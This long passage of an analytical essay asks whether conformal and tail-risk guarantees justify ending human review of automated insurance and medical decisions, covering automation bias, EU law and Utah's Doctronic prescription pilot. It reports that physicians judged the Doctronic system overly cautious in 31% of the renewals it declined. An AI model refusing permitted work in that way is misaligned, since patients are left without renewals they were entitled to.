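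The insurer needs far fewer checks if it knows which claims the failure can affect. If it can affect only urgent claims, and these are 1% of the total, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 among all claims is 1 in 100 among urgent ones. Ruling that out takes 299 checks instead of 29,956. But the insurer has to recognise every urgent claim. If the model refuses a claim because it mistook chest pain for a routine complaint, a sample of urgent claims selected by the model's own labels will not include it.

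### Limits on the worst cases

Other methods limit the tail of the loss distribution instead of its average. The 99% value at risk is the loss that 99% of cases do not exceed. The 99% conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss among the worst 1% of cases.

| Measure | Overpaying model | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Average loss | $5 | About $25 |
| 99% value at risk | $100 | $100 |
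| 99% CVaR | $100 | $2,098 |

Value at risk misses the wrongful refusals completely, because they affect fewer than 1% of claims. CVaR includes them.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, bound both measures with a calibration-conditional guarantee. They sort the calibration losses and calculate, for each one, a minimum share of new cases whose loss will be no larger. All these minimum shares hold at once at the chosen confidence level, for any distribution of independent losses. The minimum share for the largest calibration loss is always below 100%, and the method assigns the remaining share the largest possible loss. This gives a pessimistic loss distribution, from which the user can calculate the average, the value at risk or the CVaR.

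With 999 claims and 95% confidence, about 0.3% of the probability lies beyond the largest observed loss. If the maximum possible loss is $100,000, the bound on the overpaying model's 99% CVaR is therefore at least $30,000, though the true value is $100.

Snell and colleagues found a milder version of this gap when they tested a model that listed the objects in photographs. The loss, between 0 and 1, combined missed objects with false alarms. With 500 labelled photographs, the tightest guarantee for the average loss was 0.055, close to the actual 0.048. For the worst 10% of photographs, the tightest guarantee was 0.419, about twice the actual 0.207. One standard inequality gave a guarantee of 1.0, which is true of any model because the loss can't exceed 1.

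Reducing the worst losses can also increase the average loss. On another set of images, choosing the threshold with the lowest guaranteed bound on CVaR reduced that bound from 0.664 to 0.627 but raised the guaranteed bound on average loss from 0.156 to 0.353.

Yeh and colleagues extend conformal risk control to CVaR, with a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. To limit the worst 1% of losses, their method takes the part of each loss, and of the assumed maximum, that exceeds a chosen level and multiplies it by 100. To keep its 99% CVaR below $500, the insurer would need at least 19,999 calibration claims, even if none of them showed a loss. In the battery experiment, the CVaR stayed within its limit on test data. But applying the same limit to the worst 1% of outcomes instead of the worst 10% reduced a score that combined profit with battery health and flexibility from 35.6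 to 9.0.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit on CVaR to filter toxic text from language models. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and an automatic scorer rates their toxicity. The system keeps only responses that score below a threshold, and the loss is the worst human toxicity rating among them. Calibration picks the most permissive threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the CVaR stays within the limit. If no response passes, the system can decline to answer.

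The experiment used 10,000 prompts with the language model LLaMA 2 7B, 60% of them for calibration. The CVaR stayed within its limit for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of responses. The "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity model, and the automatic scorer was a deliberately biased version of that model. The experiment shows that the method can correct for a poor scorer, but it did not test the method against real people's judgements. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of large samples.

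In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 200 calibration cases. It kept the CVaR within the limit in about 84% of trials on each of three tasks, below the guaranteed 90%. However, they measured the CVaR on 500 test cases, whereas Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole population. By a rough calculation, noise in the test cases alone would reduce 90% to about 86%, so the method fell short by less than the comparison suggests.

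The new method guarantees the result for a finite test batch, and it met the limit in at least 92.5% of trials. Bounds like those of Snell and colleagues never failed, but they were so conservative that the CVaR stayed below 0.1 when the limit was 0.4. The new method still assumes independent cases and a known maximum loss.

In every study except the battery study, the "tail" cases were quite common. The worst 10% of 500 photographs is 50 photographs, and the worst 20% of 200 cases is 40 cases. The refusing model's dangerous errors are much rarer, affecting 1 claim in 5,000.

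A failure's absence from the calibration data does not prove that it never happens, and no refinement of these methods can change that. Suppose a failure happens on 1 claim in 20,000. A sample of 999 claims has a 95% chance of containing no such failure, so the insurer usually could not tell from the data whether the failure is rare or never happens. A valid method has to allow for the possibility that it is rare, which it does by assigning the maximum loss to the part of the distribution not represented in the sample.

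A smaller bound requires knowledge from outside the sample. An engineer might know that the payment software cannot send more than $1,000. A statistician might assume that very large losses follow the same pattern as moderately large ones. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) replaces the maximum loss with a limit on the average of the loss raised to some power between 1 and 2. This allows unbounded losses, but the insurer can't confirm such a limit from a sample without disasters. If the failure is new, such as a fault in next month's software, the old claims are not exchangeable with the new ones, and even the 3/n bound on how often it occurs does not apply.

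### Errors that arrive together

At an error rate of 1%, a million decisions produce 10,000 errors on average. The insurer decides a million claims in ten months. If the errors are independent, almost every month will have between 900 and 1,100 of them, so the insurer can budget for them and hire staff to correct them.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a software fault makes the system decide every claim wrongly. Each claim still has a 1% chance of a wrong decision, and the average is still 1,000 errors a month. But most months have none, and one month in a hundred has 100,000. The expected loss per claim is the same in both cases, so a bound on it cannot distinguish them. A per-claim CVaR cannot distinguish them either, because it too is calculated from the losses on one claim at a time.

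The total matters when the organisation can correct only a limited number of errors at a time. Adjusters who can reopen 1,000 claims a month could handle the steady errors, but would need more than eight years to reopen the 100,000. If several insurers bought the same model, the fault could affect all of them in the same week.

Shared faults also reduce the effective sample size. A month of 100,000 claims gives only one observation of whether a month-long fault occurred. To show with 95% confidence that such faults occur in fewer than 1% of months, the insurer would need 299 months without one, or about 25 years. It can learn more by testing each software update on stored claims, releasing it to a small share of customers first, and stopping automation when the refusal rate jumps.

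Deng's Bitcoin results show that an error rate can meet its limit on average but exceed it in some periods. Over the whole test, 1.93% of approved transactions were fraudulent, just inside the 2% limit. Deng also compared the error rate for each type of automated decision with its limit in each period, and the rate exceeded the limit in 19.6% of these comparisons. Some of these excesses are ordinary noise in small batches, and the guarantee does not cover individual batches.

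### Comparing with human reviewers

Adjusters miss rare events too. An adjuster who decides 1,000 claims a month might encounter a particular dangerous mistake once in several years, and few insurers have checked 29,956 of their adjusters' decisions. Defenders of automation can fairly object that premise 5 should not require proof that human review has never provided. The relevant comparison is between the severe errors made under automation and those made under human review.

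This is a good objection to an absolute standard, but it does not show that the model is as safe as the adjusters. If nobody has measured either rate, the insurer doesn't know which is lower. The model's errors may also cluster differently from the adjusters' errors. With 100 adjusters, one person's misunderstanding affects about 1,000 claims a month, while a fault in the model can affect all 100,000. A mistaken instruction to the whole department would also affect them all.

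The insurer could settle much of this before it ends human review. It would run the model on incoming claims while adjusters continue to decide them without seeing its output. A panel of senior adjusters and doctors would then examine the claims on which the model and the adjusters disagree, without knowing which answer came from the model. The panel could skip the other claims, because the model and the adjuster are both right or both wrong on each of them, so they don't affect the difference in error rates. The panel would need a severity scale fixed in advance and later medical records to establish who was harmed.

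Suppose the model or the adjusters make severe errors on 2 claims in 10,000, and the other makes them on 1 in 10,000. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level would require at most about 235,000 claims, which the insurer receives in under three months. If the model and the adjusters disagree on 5% of these claims, the panel has about 12,000 to examine.

Such a trial would measure ordinary severe errors, but in three months it would include few software updates and perhaps no shared faults. To measure shared faults, the insurer would need several years of incident records from other users of the model and comparable records of department-wide mistakes by adjusters.

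## What human review does besides catching errors

Premise 6 is that human review adds nothing else worth its cost. This concerns only the claims the rule would pay automatically, since adjusters handle the doubtful ones either way. Reviewing these claims also supplies correct answers for calibration, but random audits can do that with far fewer adjusters. The premise then depends on how many of the model's mistakes an adjuster would catch, and on what an adjuster does for claimants that no error rate measures.

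### How well people check machines

The first argument against human review is that reviewers are tempted to agree with the answers they check. An adjuster who checks accepted claims sees answers that are nearly always right, on claims that look ordinary.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong answers from an AI would mislead 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from the language model GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole adjusted gap came from the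 three altered cases, the planted errors lowered the average score on those cases by about 28 points.

Psychologists call this deference automation bias, and the evidence for it long predates language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites work from 1999 in which people doing flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI.

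Giving reviewers more time for research may not help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI system's answers, knowing it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". None of the procedures tested had an overall advantage. In the first study, arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong. In the second, participants researched the question online and became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

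Reviewers' attention also fades. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even highly motivated people start to miss things after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. If 3% of the 1,000 accepted claims an adjuster checks each month are wrong, the adjuster has to find 30 errors among 970 correct answers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does, and that approval without comprehension is meaningless. It cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which 52 mostly junior software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for those without one. This suggests that people who start their careers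 with such tools may never acquire reviewing skills, though a single session can't show that experienced reviewers lose theirs.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Drawing on evidence of this kind, he argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight therefore makes things worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt a dubious algorithm on the grounds that a person remains in control, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame that person. Green thinks agencies should have to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit this case to the public for approval.

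Green's argument counts against nominal review, but it doesn't imply that the insurer should drop review and keep the model. A model that is too flawed to use with a weak reviewer shouldn't be used with no reviewer either. A coverage guarantee could also legitimise a bad system in the way Green describes, by giving managers a number to cite.

There is some evidence on the other side. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) studies AI pipelines that carry out social science research, and concludes that human oversight makes their output reliable. Three PhD-level economists or social scientists rated all 280 runs without knowing which version of the pipeline had produced them. However, the study counted a run as a success if the person in charge found a design flaw and refused to approve the work. This is reasonable when the aim is to keep bad papers out of journals, but it rewards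 strictness even when little usable research comes out. An insurer can't count a stuck claim as a success, because the claimant still needs an answer.

Even those three experts, working from the same written criteria, disagreed fairly often. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judgement were yes-or-no and half the answers were yes, a κ of 0.67 would mean they disagreed on about one case in six.

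It is unclear how far this applies to working adjusters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. A working adjuster may be more bored than a volunteer in an experiment, but can also call the repair shop to check a detail. The insurer can measure how well its own adjusters catch errors by slipping claims with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they correct before payment.

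### What people do with prediction sets

Review might work better if the adjuster saw a prediction set instead of a single answer. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which an expert has to choose from the set. The system searches for the coverage level at which the expert would be most accurate. In an experiment reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023), 2,751 participants labelled images. They were more accurate when they had to pick from the set than when they could overrule it.

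*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* reported a similarly hopeful result in 2024. In a randomised trial, participants did better with conformal sets, which are larger for harder cases, than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage.

Later results were less encouraging. Cresswell and colleagues' study of disparate impact found that sets with more equal coverage helped some groups less. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that conformal sets are in general not the ones that make people most accurate. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the experiments in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* and found the effects small. In one experiment, conformal sets had their largest advantage on images unlike the model's training data, where they improved accuracy by only 4 percentage points over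 a plain list of the model's top answers.

People also use prediction sets in different ways. Some participants formed their own judgement before checking whether it was in the set, while others read the set first and considered only those answers. Clinicians in one interview study described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. Sets with the same coverage can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on who uses them.

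### Why coverage does not settle a decision

Hullman and colleagues explain the weak link between coverage and good decisions with standard decision theory. Let S be the unknown state of the world, such as whether a claim is honest, and let L(a, S) be the loss from taking action a in that state. Someone who receives a signal V, such as a probability or a prediction set, should choose the action with the lowest expected loss given V. The value of the signal is how much this lowers the expected loss, compared with the best single action for every case:

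value of V = minₐ E[L(a, S)] − E[ minₐ E[L(a, S) | V] ]

Coverage appears nowhere in this formula. Even a method that ignores the claim can have 95% coverage, and its value is zero.

The insurer's rule shows the problem. It includes an answer in the set if the answer's probability is at least 0.20. Suppose the model gives a claim a probability of 0.81 for "pay in full" and 0.19 for "open a fraud investigation", and these probabilities are accurate. Suppose also that investigating an honest claimant costs $500, while paying a fraudster loses the whole claim. The set contains only "pay in full", so the system pays.

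| Size of the claim | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from investigating | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $190 | $405 | Pay |
| $10,000 | $1,900 | $405 | Investigate |

The two claims have the same prediction set under the same guarantee, but different best actions. To choose well, the insurer needs the probabilities, which the set discards, and the losses, which it never included.

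A prediction set is enough for one kind of decision-maker. Hullman and colleagues report that someone who knows only the set and its coverage, and wants the lowest limit on their loss that holds with 95% probability, should take the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. This rule could suit a doctor who has to rule out dangerous conditions, but an insurer that pays 80,000 claims a month cares more about the average loss in each class of claims.

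Hullman and colleagues also consider what the reviewer knows. They expect automation to give the best decisions if the adjuster has no information beyond the model's. Decades of studies comparing clinical judgement with statistical prediction support this, at least for cases like those the statistical model learned from. But an adjuster may know more, perhaps from a telephone call or from years of dealing with the same builder. The model's probability can then be badly wrong for the claim under review, even if it is right on average.

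The dispute over reviewers' accuracy may depend mainly on whether reviewers know things the model doesn't. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed earlier experiments in which simple oversight had worked well, and found that the human judges probably succeeded because they had knowledge the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, unless it comes from information the model never receives. The insurer can look for such information in its own records by checking whether, among claims to which the model gives the same probability, an adjuster's independent judgement still predicts the correct answer.

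### What an error rate leaves out

Measuring an error rate means comparing the system's answers with recorded ones, which assumes that someone asked the right question and that the file contained the information needed to answer it.

Suppose a family files a claim for a burst pipe, and their photographs show water dripping onto an electrical panel. The system correctly answers "Pay in full." An adjuster who looked at the photographs would also call the family and tell them to switch off the power. None of the four answers includes this warning, so an audit that checked only the payment would record a success.

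Adjusters also ask for missing evidence. Decision theory can represent this by treating "get another photograph first" as an action with its own cost. The accept-or-escalate rule does something similar by escalating a claim when the model's confidence is low. But the model's confidence can be high precisely because the file lacks the document that would raise a doubt.

A claimant whose claim is denied deserves a reason based on her policy and her evidence, because she can't dispute the decision without one. Knowing that the system is right 95% of the time doesn't tell her why her claim was denied. A language model's explanation may have little to do with what produced the decision. People also invent reasons afterwards, but a claimant can question an adjuster, who may then reverse the decision.

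Appeals need someone with the authority to change the outcome, but that person can step in after the decision, so appeals can continue without routine review. They are a poor substitute for routine review when claimants don't know they were underpaid, or are too ill or busy to complain. Those claimants may well belong to the groups for whom the model works worst.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for meaningful control. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An adjuster who approves a claim every 20 seconds hardly meets the second condition, while the manager who chose the error limit, reads the audits and can switch the system off comes closer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, recommends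 recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

So responsibility doesn't require an adjuster on every claim, and neither does a proper appeal. A person who reads only the refusals can give reasons for them. But someone has to look at a claim before it is paid to notice the electrical panel or ask for the missing document. Premise 6 is false for claims where those two tasks matter. It is much more plausible for cracked windscreens, where there is usually little to notice.

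This affects which claims the insurer should send to its adjusters. *Beyond accuracy* points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence, although its experiment did not test the reviewers. A conformal rule selects claims based on the model's uncertainty. The insurer can add its own rules, such as sending an adjuster every claim that mentions an injury, a child or a house without heating, however confident the model is.

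### When review is worth its cost

For each class of claims, the insurer can compare the cost of review with the losses that review prevents. Let e be the model's error rate in the class, s the share of those errors that adjusters catch and correct (their sensitivity), f the share of correct answers that they wrongly change, and L the loss per error. Per claim,

value of review = e·s·L − (1 − e)·f·L

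The first term is the loss that adjusters prevent, and the second is the loss they cause. The insurer should automate the class if this value, plus whatever the adjusters' other work is worth, is below the cost of a review.

Suppose the model is wrong on 3% of accepted claims, as the 1,000 audits in the earlier example found. Adjusters catch 70% of its errors and spoil 0.5% of its correct answers. Each error costs $400, and each review costs $8, or ten minutes of an adjuster's time. Adjusters then prevent $8.40 of loss per claim and cause $1.94, so review is worth $6.46. That is less than $8, and automation wins. Most single changes to these figures reverse the answer:

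| Change | Value of review per claim | Cost of review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.46 | $8 | Automate |
| The model is wrong on 5% of claims | $12.10 | $8 | Review |
| Each error costs $600 | $9.69 | $8 | Review |
| Adjusters catch 90% of errors | $8.86 | $8 | Review |
| A review costs $6 | $6.46 | $6 | Review |
| Adjusters catch only 40% of errors | $2.86 | $8 | Automate |

The statistical guarantee covers only one of these inputs, the error rate, and gives only an upper limit for it. In this example, automation is cheaper when the error rate is below about 3.5%, so a guarantee of at most 5% doesn't show which option is cheaper. The audits couldn't rule out a rate as high as 3.8%, which is still slightly above the break-even rate, and at 3.8% review would be worth $8.72.

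The loss per error, L, is the easiest input to get wrong. A $400 underpayment costs the claimant $400 and saves the insurer the same amount, so an insurer that counted only its own money would find underpayments profitable. L has to include claimants' losses and rare, very large errors. If one accepted claim in 5,000 carried a $100,000 error, and adjusters caught 70% of those too, catching them would add $14 to the average value of a review, which alone is more than a review costs.

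The last row of the table raises a problem, because the case for removing adjusters gets stronger as they get worse at checking. An insurer could give them too little time, measure how few errors they catch, and conclude that they are useless. A fair comparison would use the best review the insurer could buy. For example, adjusters might write down their own answer before they see the model's. If this raised the share of errors they catch to 90% and the cost of a review to $8.50, review would be worth $8.86 and the insurer should keep it.

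In the original example, automating 80,000 claims saves $640,000 a month in adjusters' time and lets through $516,800 in extra losses, for a net gain of $123,200. The insurer has to pay for whatever replaces review out of that gain. At the same wage, 1,000 one-hour audits would cost $48,000 and 800 extra one-hour appeals would cost $38,400, leaving $36,800, or 46 cents a claim. The insurer can then assess premise 6 by asking whether noticing dripping water and requesting missing documents is worth more than 46 cents a claim in this class. If it is, adjusters should keep reading the claims.

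This rule compares totals, so the insurer should also run the calculation separately for any group that could bear more than its share of the errors.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, two provisions may prevent the insurer from deciding on cost alone, and neither is about error rates.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,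 training and authority.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, postponing both articles without changing their wording. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as decisions about credit or public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well.

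Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A valid error bound could therefore help to show that lighter oversight is enough and help overseers understand the system's limits. It can't satisfy the article by itself, because someone must also be able to reverse a decision or stop the system. An accept-or-escalate rule with random audits could plausibly comply, but only if someone such as a manager can halt it, no matter how low its error rate is.

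Article 14 may not apply to the insurer, because Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention claims handling.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing an insurance claim would normally qualify. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Where the insurer relies on a contract or on consent, the claimant can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

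The protections in Article 22 of the GDPR don't depend on a system's accuracy. A system that wrongly refused one claim in a million would still make decisions based solely on automated processing, so a coverage guarantee can't remove those decisions from the article's scope or replace the claimant's right to human intervention. A guarantee can still help, because the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding, calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures that minimise the risk of errors. Where an exception in Article 22 applies, human intervention can also come after the decision, at the claimant's request, so the insurer may end routine review if it keeps people who can hear the claimant's case and change the result.

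Adding a token reviewer doesn't avoid Article 22 either. According to guidelines from EU data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An adjuster who approves every refusal the system proposes probably fails this test.

Article 22 may change, but the existing text applies until the EU institutions adopt a new one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as credit and employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, appeared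 to drop the change in an early draft of its position. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks on a final text could begin only after the European Parliament had settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

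## How guarantees and agreement rates are used to justify deployment

People who argue in public for less review rarely state all six premises. Some companies and medical writers cite a conformal guarantee and overstate what it covers. In Utah, where a pilot programme is due to phase out physicians' checks on individual prescription renewals, the state and the company cite how often an AI system agrees with doctors.

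### Claims about conformal guarantees

Azirella's *Conformal Prediction*, a web page for customers, describes software agents that make supply-chain decisions, such as how much stock to order. An agent acts alone if its prediction set contains only one action. Otherwise, it informs a person, who inspects the options. Azirella advertises the guarantee as "Not an estimate, a proof" and adds "No assumptions required".

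A proof exists, but it applies to a threshold estimated from past cases and requires exchangeability. Azirella's other phrase, "No distributional assumptions", is easier to defend because the data can have any distribution.

Azirella also promises that when agents are 85% confident of an outcome, such as preventing a stockout, they are right at least 85% of the time. Conformal prediction doesn't ensure this, because it uses a cut-off chosen so that enough prediction sets contain the correct answer, and doesn't change the model's probabilities.

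The rule for acting alone has the usual problem that 90% coverage doesn't mean 90% of the unreviewed decisions are right. For changing conditions, Azirella cites adaptive methods, but these guarantee coverage only as a long-run average and need to be given the correct answers afterwards. A retailer gets those answers sooner than an insurer because it sees its sales within days, but once a product sells out, sales no longer show how many customers wanted it.

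In medicine, the most common overstatement is about uncertainty for the individual patient. A commentary in *Nature Medicine* starts from "the vital clinical fact that each patient is a unique person" and recommends conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". It proposes that a model abstain when it is unsure, so that a human expert can take over. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, quotes both phrases as an example of the first of four misreadings she found in medical papers.

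The 95% coverage guarantee is an average over patients. It is easy to misread as applying to each patient because the method uses each patient's details, so one patient may get a single diagnosis and another may get four.

The score measures how badly an answer fits the model's prediction. The second misreading, found in some papers, is that it measures how strange a new patient is, so that a high score would show that the data had changed. But if an insurer starts to cover electric scooters, its model may confidently give a scooter claim the wrong answer, and that answer will get a low score.

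Other papers acknowledge that ordinary coverage guarantees fail when the data change, but then cite newer methods as if these required no knowledge of the change. Hullman points out that even the method of Gibbs and colleagues, which she thinks makes the fewest assumptions, requires the user to choose a class of functions that covers the expected shifts. A hospital that builds this class from age and sex but not scanner model gets no guarantee when it replaces its scanner.

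Critics make the fourth misreading. They observe that split conformal prediction can fail for subgroups or under distribution shift, and conclude that conformal methods in general are unreliable. This ignores the versions with guarantees for each class or group. Hullman's point also applies to the argument about human review, because showing that marginal coverage is too weak to justify removing it does not show that a stronger guarantee would be too weak as well.

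A reader who works with health insurance claims commented under Hullman's post that coverage had held up very well over long periods, even through Covid. This is only an anecdote, and the predictions were mostly of annual costs, but it suggests that a broken assumption doesn't always lead to a large loss of coverage. The same reader doubted that coverage across a population gives an individual patient much reason to accept an invasive test.

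### Recht's objections and Cherian's reply

The computer scientist Ben Recht criticised conformal guarantees more fundamentally in a series of blog posts. In *On conformal prediction*, John Cherian, a co-author of the method for overlapping groups, responds to two of Recht's objections, both about marginal coverage. Suppose a university admissions officer wants a range that will probably contain an applicant's final grade. The promised 95% is an average over applicants and calibration sets, but she has one applicant to assess and one set of records to calibrate on.

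Cherian answers the objection about the records by comparing conformal prediction with what someone who had never heard of it would do. That person would sort the model's errors on 100 past students and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. Split conformal prediction uses the 96th, which raises average coverage from 94.1% to 95.0%, but coverage varies between sets of 100 students with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. With 1,000 students, the correction adds a tenth of a point and the standard deviation is 0.7 points. Chance variation between samples therefore affects coverage more than the correction that makes the theorem exact, and its relative importance increases as the sample grows.

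Cherian suggests viewing the method as removing a small bias from an estimate. The correction is most useful when the limit is strict and the sample is small. With 100 students and a 1% limit, it cuts the average miss rate from 1.98% to 0.99%. For larger samples, he attributes most of the benefit to a well-chosen score and to keeping the calibration cases out of training.

Much of the objection holds even if this reply is correct. Cherian himself calls methods impractical if they are exact on average but can be far off for the data actually drawn. An organisation that wants to end review would need a calibration-conditional bound instead of an average guarantee.

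He leaves the objection about the individual applicant for another post, but questions whether people want coverage for an exact input. Once every pixel of a photograph is fixed, what it shows may no longer be random. If so, the prediction set either contains the right label or doesn't, and coverage for that photograph is 0% or 100%. The same is true of an insurance claim if the right answer can be determined from its file. A figure of 95% can then describe only a group of claims, which is another reason for the insurer to choose its groups carefully.

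### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs through an AI system made by Doctronic. The case for this pilot rests on agreement rates, meaning how often physicians accept the system's decisions, rather than on a conformal guarantee.

A 2024 state law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products. To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks an electronic prescription record and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses. It then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

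This is an accept-or-escalate rule, but without a stated limit on errors. The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, with the word "Draft" still in its title. It has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy.
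2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts of these phases conflict. Medical Economics (2026) and the law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, report that physicians must review 250 renewals in each drug class. HLTH (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report that physicians will check 10% of cases in the second phase.

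The signed text supports neither version. It counts 250 patients in total, as does *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and the second phase covers all of the next 1,000. The agreed drug list has at least nine broad groups, so 250 reviews in each would mean at least 2,250 rather than 250. The office's director may amend the plan in writing, so the rules in use could have changed since.

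The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how many requests the AI approves in the first phase, how often physicians agree, and how many renewals reach the pharmacy, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. The Utah Department of Commerce's April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, says that "consistent safety" must be shown before the second phase, but it doesn't give a number either.

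A pass mark would be easy to calculate. If the state wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of renewals were wrong, the pass mark would be at most one error found by physicians among the first 250 patients, counting one renewal for each. For an error limit of 5% at the same confidence, it would be at most six.

### From 99% to 91%

Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its system with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care consultations, in a study co-authored by the company's two founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, or all but four, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. Deseret News (2026) repeated the 99% figure when the state announced the pilot, and EMARKETER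 presented it as a rate of agreement on renewal decisions rather than treatment plans.

The study did not test renewals. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from judging whether a drug prescribed a year ago is still suitable. Applying the 99.2% figure to renewals assumes that performance stays the same on a new task, but in Kotte's tests, thresholds set on one dataset usually failed on another.

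The first five months of the pilot gave more relevant evidence. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. A second physician reviewed the case if the first wanted more information, and one or the other approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the requests it did not approve. The table applies Fierce Healthcare's figures to 1,000 requests.

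| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First wants more information, second approves | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approves | 22 |
| Don't renew | Physicians agree | 193 |
| Don't renew | Physicians find this overly cautious | 87 |

So the first physician agreed with the AI on about 85% of all requests. The company's 97% is higher partly because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and one approval was enough to count as agreement. The second review could therefore only raise the rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of recommended renewals.

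But a request for more information doesn't prove that a renewal is wrong, and second physicians mostly thought the information was unnecessary, so the true error rate could be well below 9%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review.

*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises later data that Doctronic gave the state and that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published in October 2026. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The 72% in the earlier results therefore probably excludes many requests that never reached a decision. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for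 the state.

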